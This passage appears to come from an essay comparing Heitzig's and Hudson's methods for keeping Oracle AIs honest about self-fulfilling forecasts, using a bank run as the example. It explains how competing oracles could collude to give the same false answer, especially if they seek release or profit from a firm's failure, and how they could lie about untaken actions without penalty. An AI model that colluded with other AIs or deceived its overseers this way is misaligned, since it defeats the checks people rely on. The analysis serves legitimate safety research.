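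Collusion is more dangerous if the oracles want something besides a high score. If both of the firm's oracles answer 1.0, each scores zero, the same as if both answered 0.6. Lying together therefore doesn't lower their scores, and the only deterrent is that either could gain 0.08 by switching to 0.6. That deterrent is weak if both oracles want people to release them, or if both expect to profit from the firm's failure. If they also care about future questions, each can keep to the agreement because it expects the other to do the same next time.

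Armstrong's older proposal in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is to compare the answers of several isolated oracles, which is meant to make such coordination difficult. He considers keeping their motives secret from one another one of the rare cases where restricting what an oracle is told would be useful. Hudson's method needs competitors with the same knowledge of the world, so designers who wanted both protections would have to build oracles with different motives and the same evidence. Oracles trained by different companies would probably differ in both motives and evidence.

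Comparing answers also does not reward an honest oracle for exposing a false consensus. If several oracles predict that a bank will fail, their owners may treat the only one that disagrees as faulty. Competitive scoring rewards that oracle if it turns out to be right, but the owners still have to wait for the outcome, and the outcome may depend on which prediction the depositors believed.

### Different demands on readers

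Heitzig's rule requires the oracle to accurately predict how readers will react to every answer it might give, but readers can use the answer however they like. They don't have to agree on a plan or even know that the oracle accounts for their reactions. This makes the rule suitable for a public forecast, which thousands of depositors may each interpret differently. The drawback is that the answer may be too wide to help any of them.

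Hudson's method requires more of the reader, who must be able to list her possible actions and must stick to her way of choosing among them even when the oracles disagree. A hospital or a city treasurer might be able to do both. Depositors have no common list of actions and nobody to choose from it for them all, so competing forecasts of a bank run do not solve the problem of several self-fulfilling answers.

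Under Heitzig's rule, the oracle still supplies the estimates of how people would react, and small errors in them can lead to a very different answer. Under Hudson's method, the oracles can still say false things about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, because those forecasts earn no score. Very large lies are risky, since a rival might gain by getting her to take the action. She can also give the oracles a positive reason to be honest by sometimes choosing at random among actions she finds acceptable. An earlier method, from 2011, required every action to have some chance of being chosen, including catastrophic ones.

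The two ideas might work together, though neither Heitzig nor Hudson proposes combining them. Publishing a set is an action, so competing oracles could forecast what would happen after each set the owners might publish, and ordinary code could then apply Heitzig's rule to those forecasts. A forecast can be checked only if its set is published, so the owners would sometimes have to publish a different set at random. If a bank's depositors are already nervous, even one such trial could start a run.
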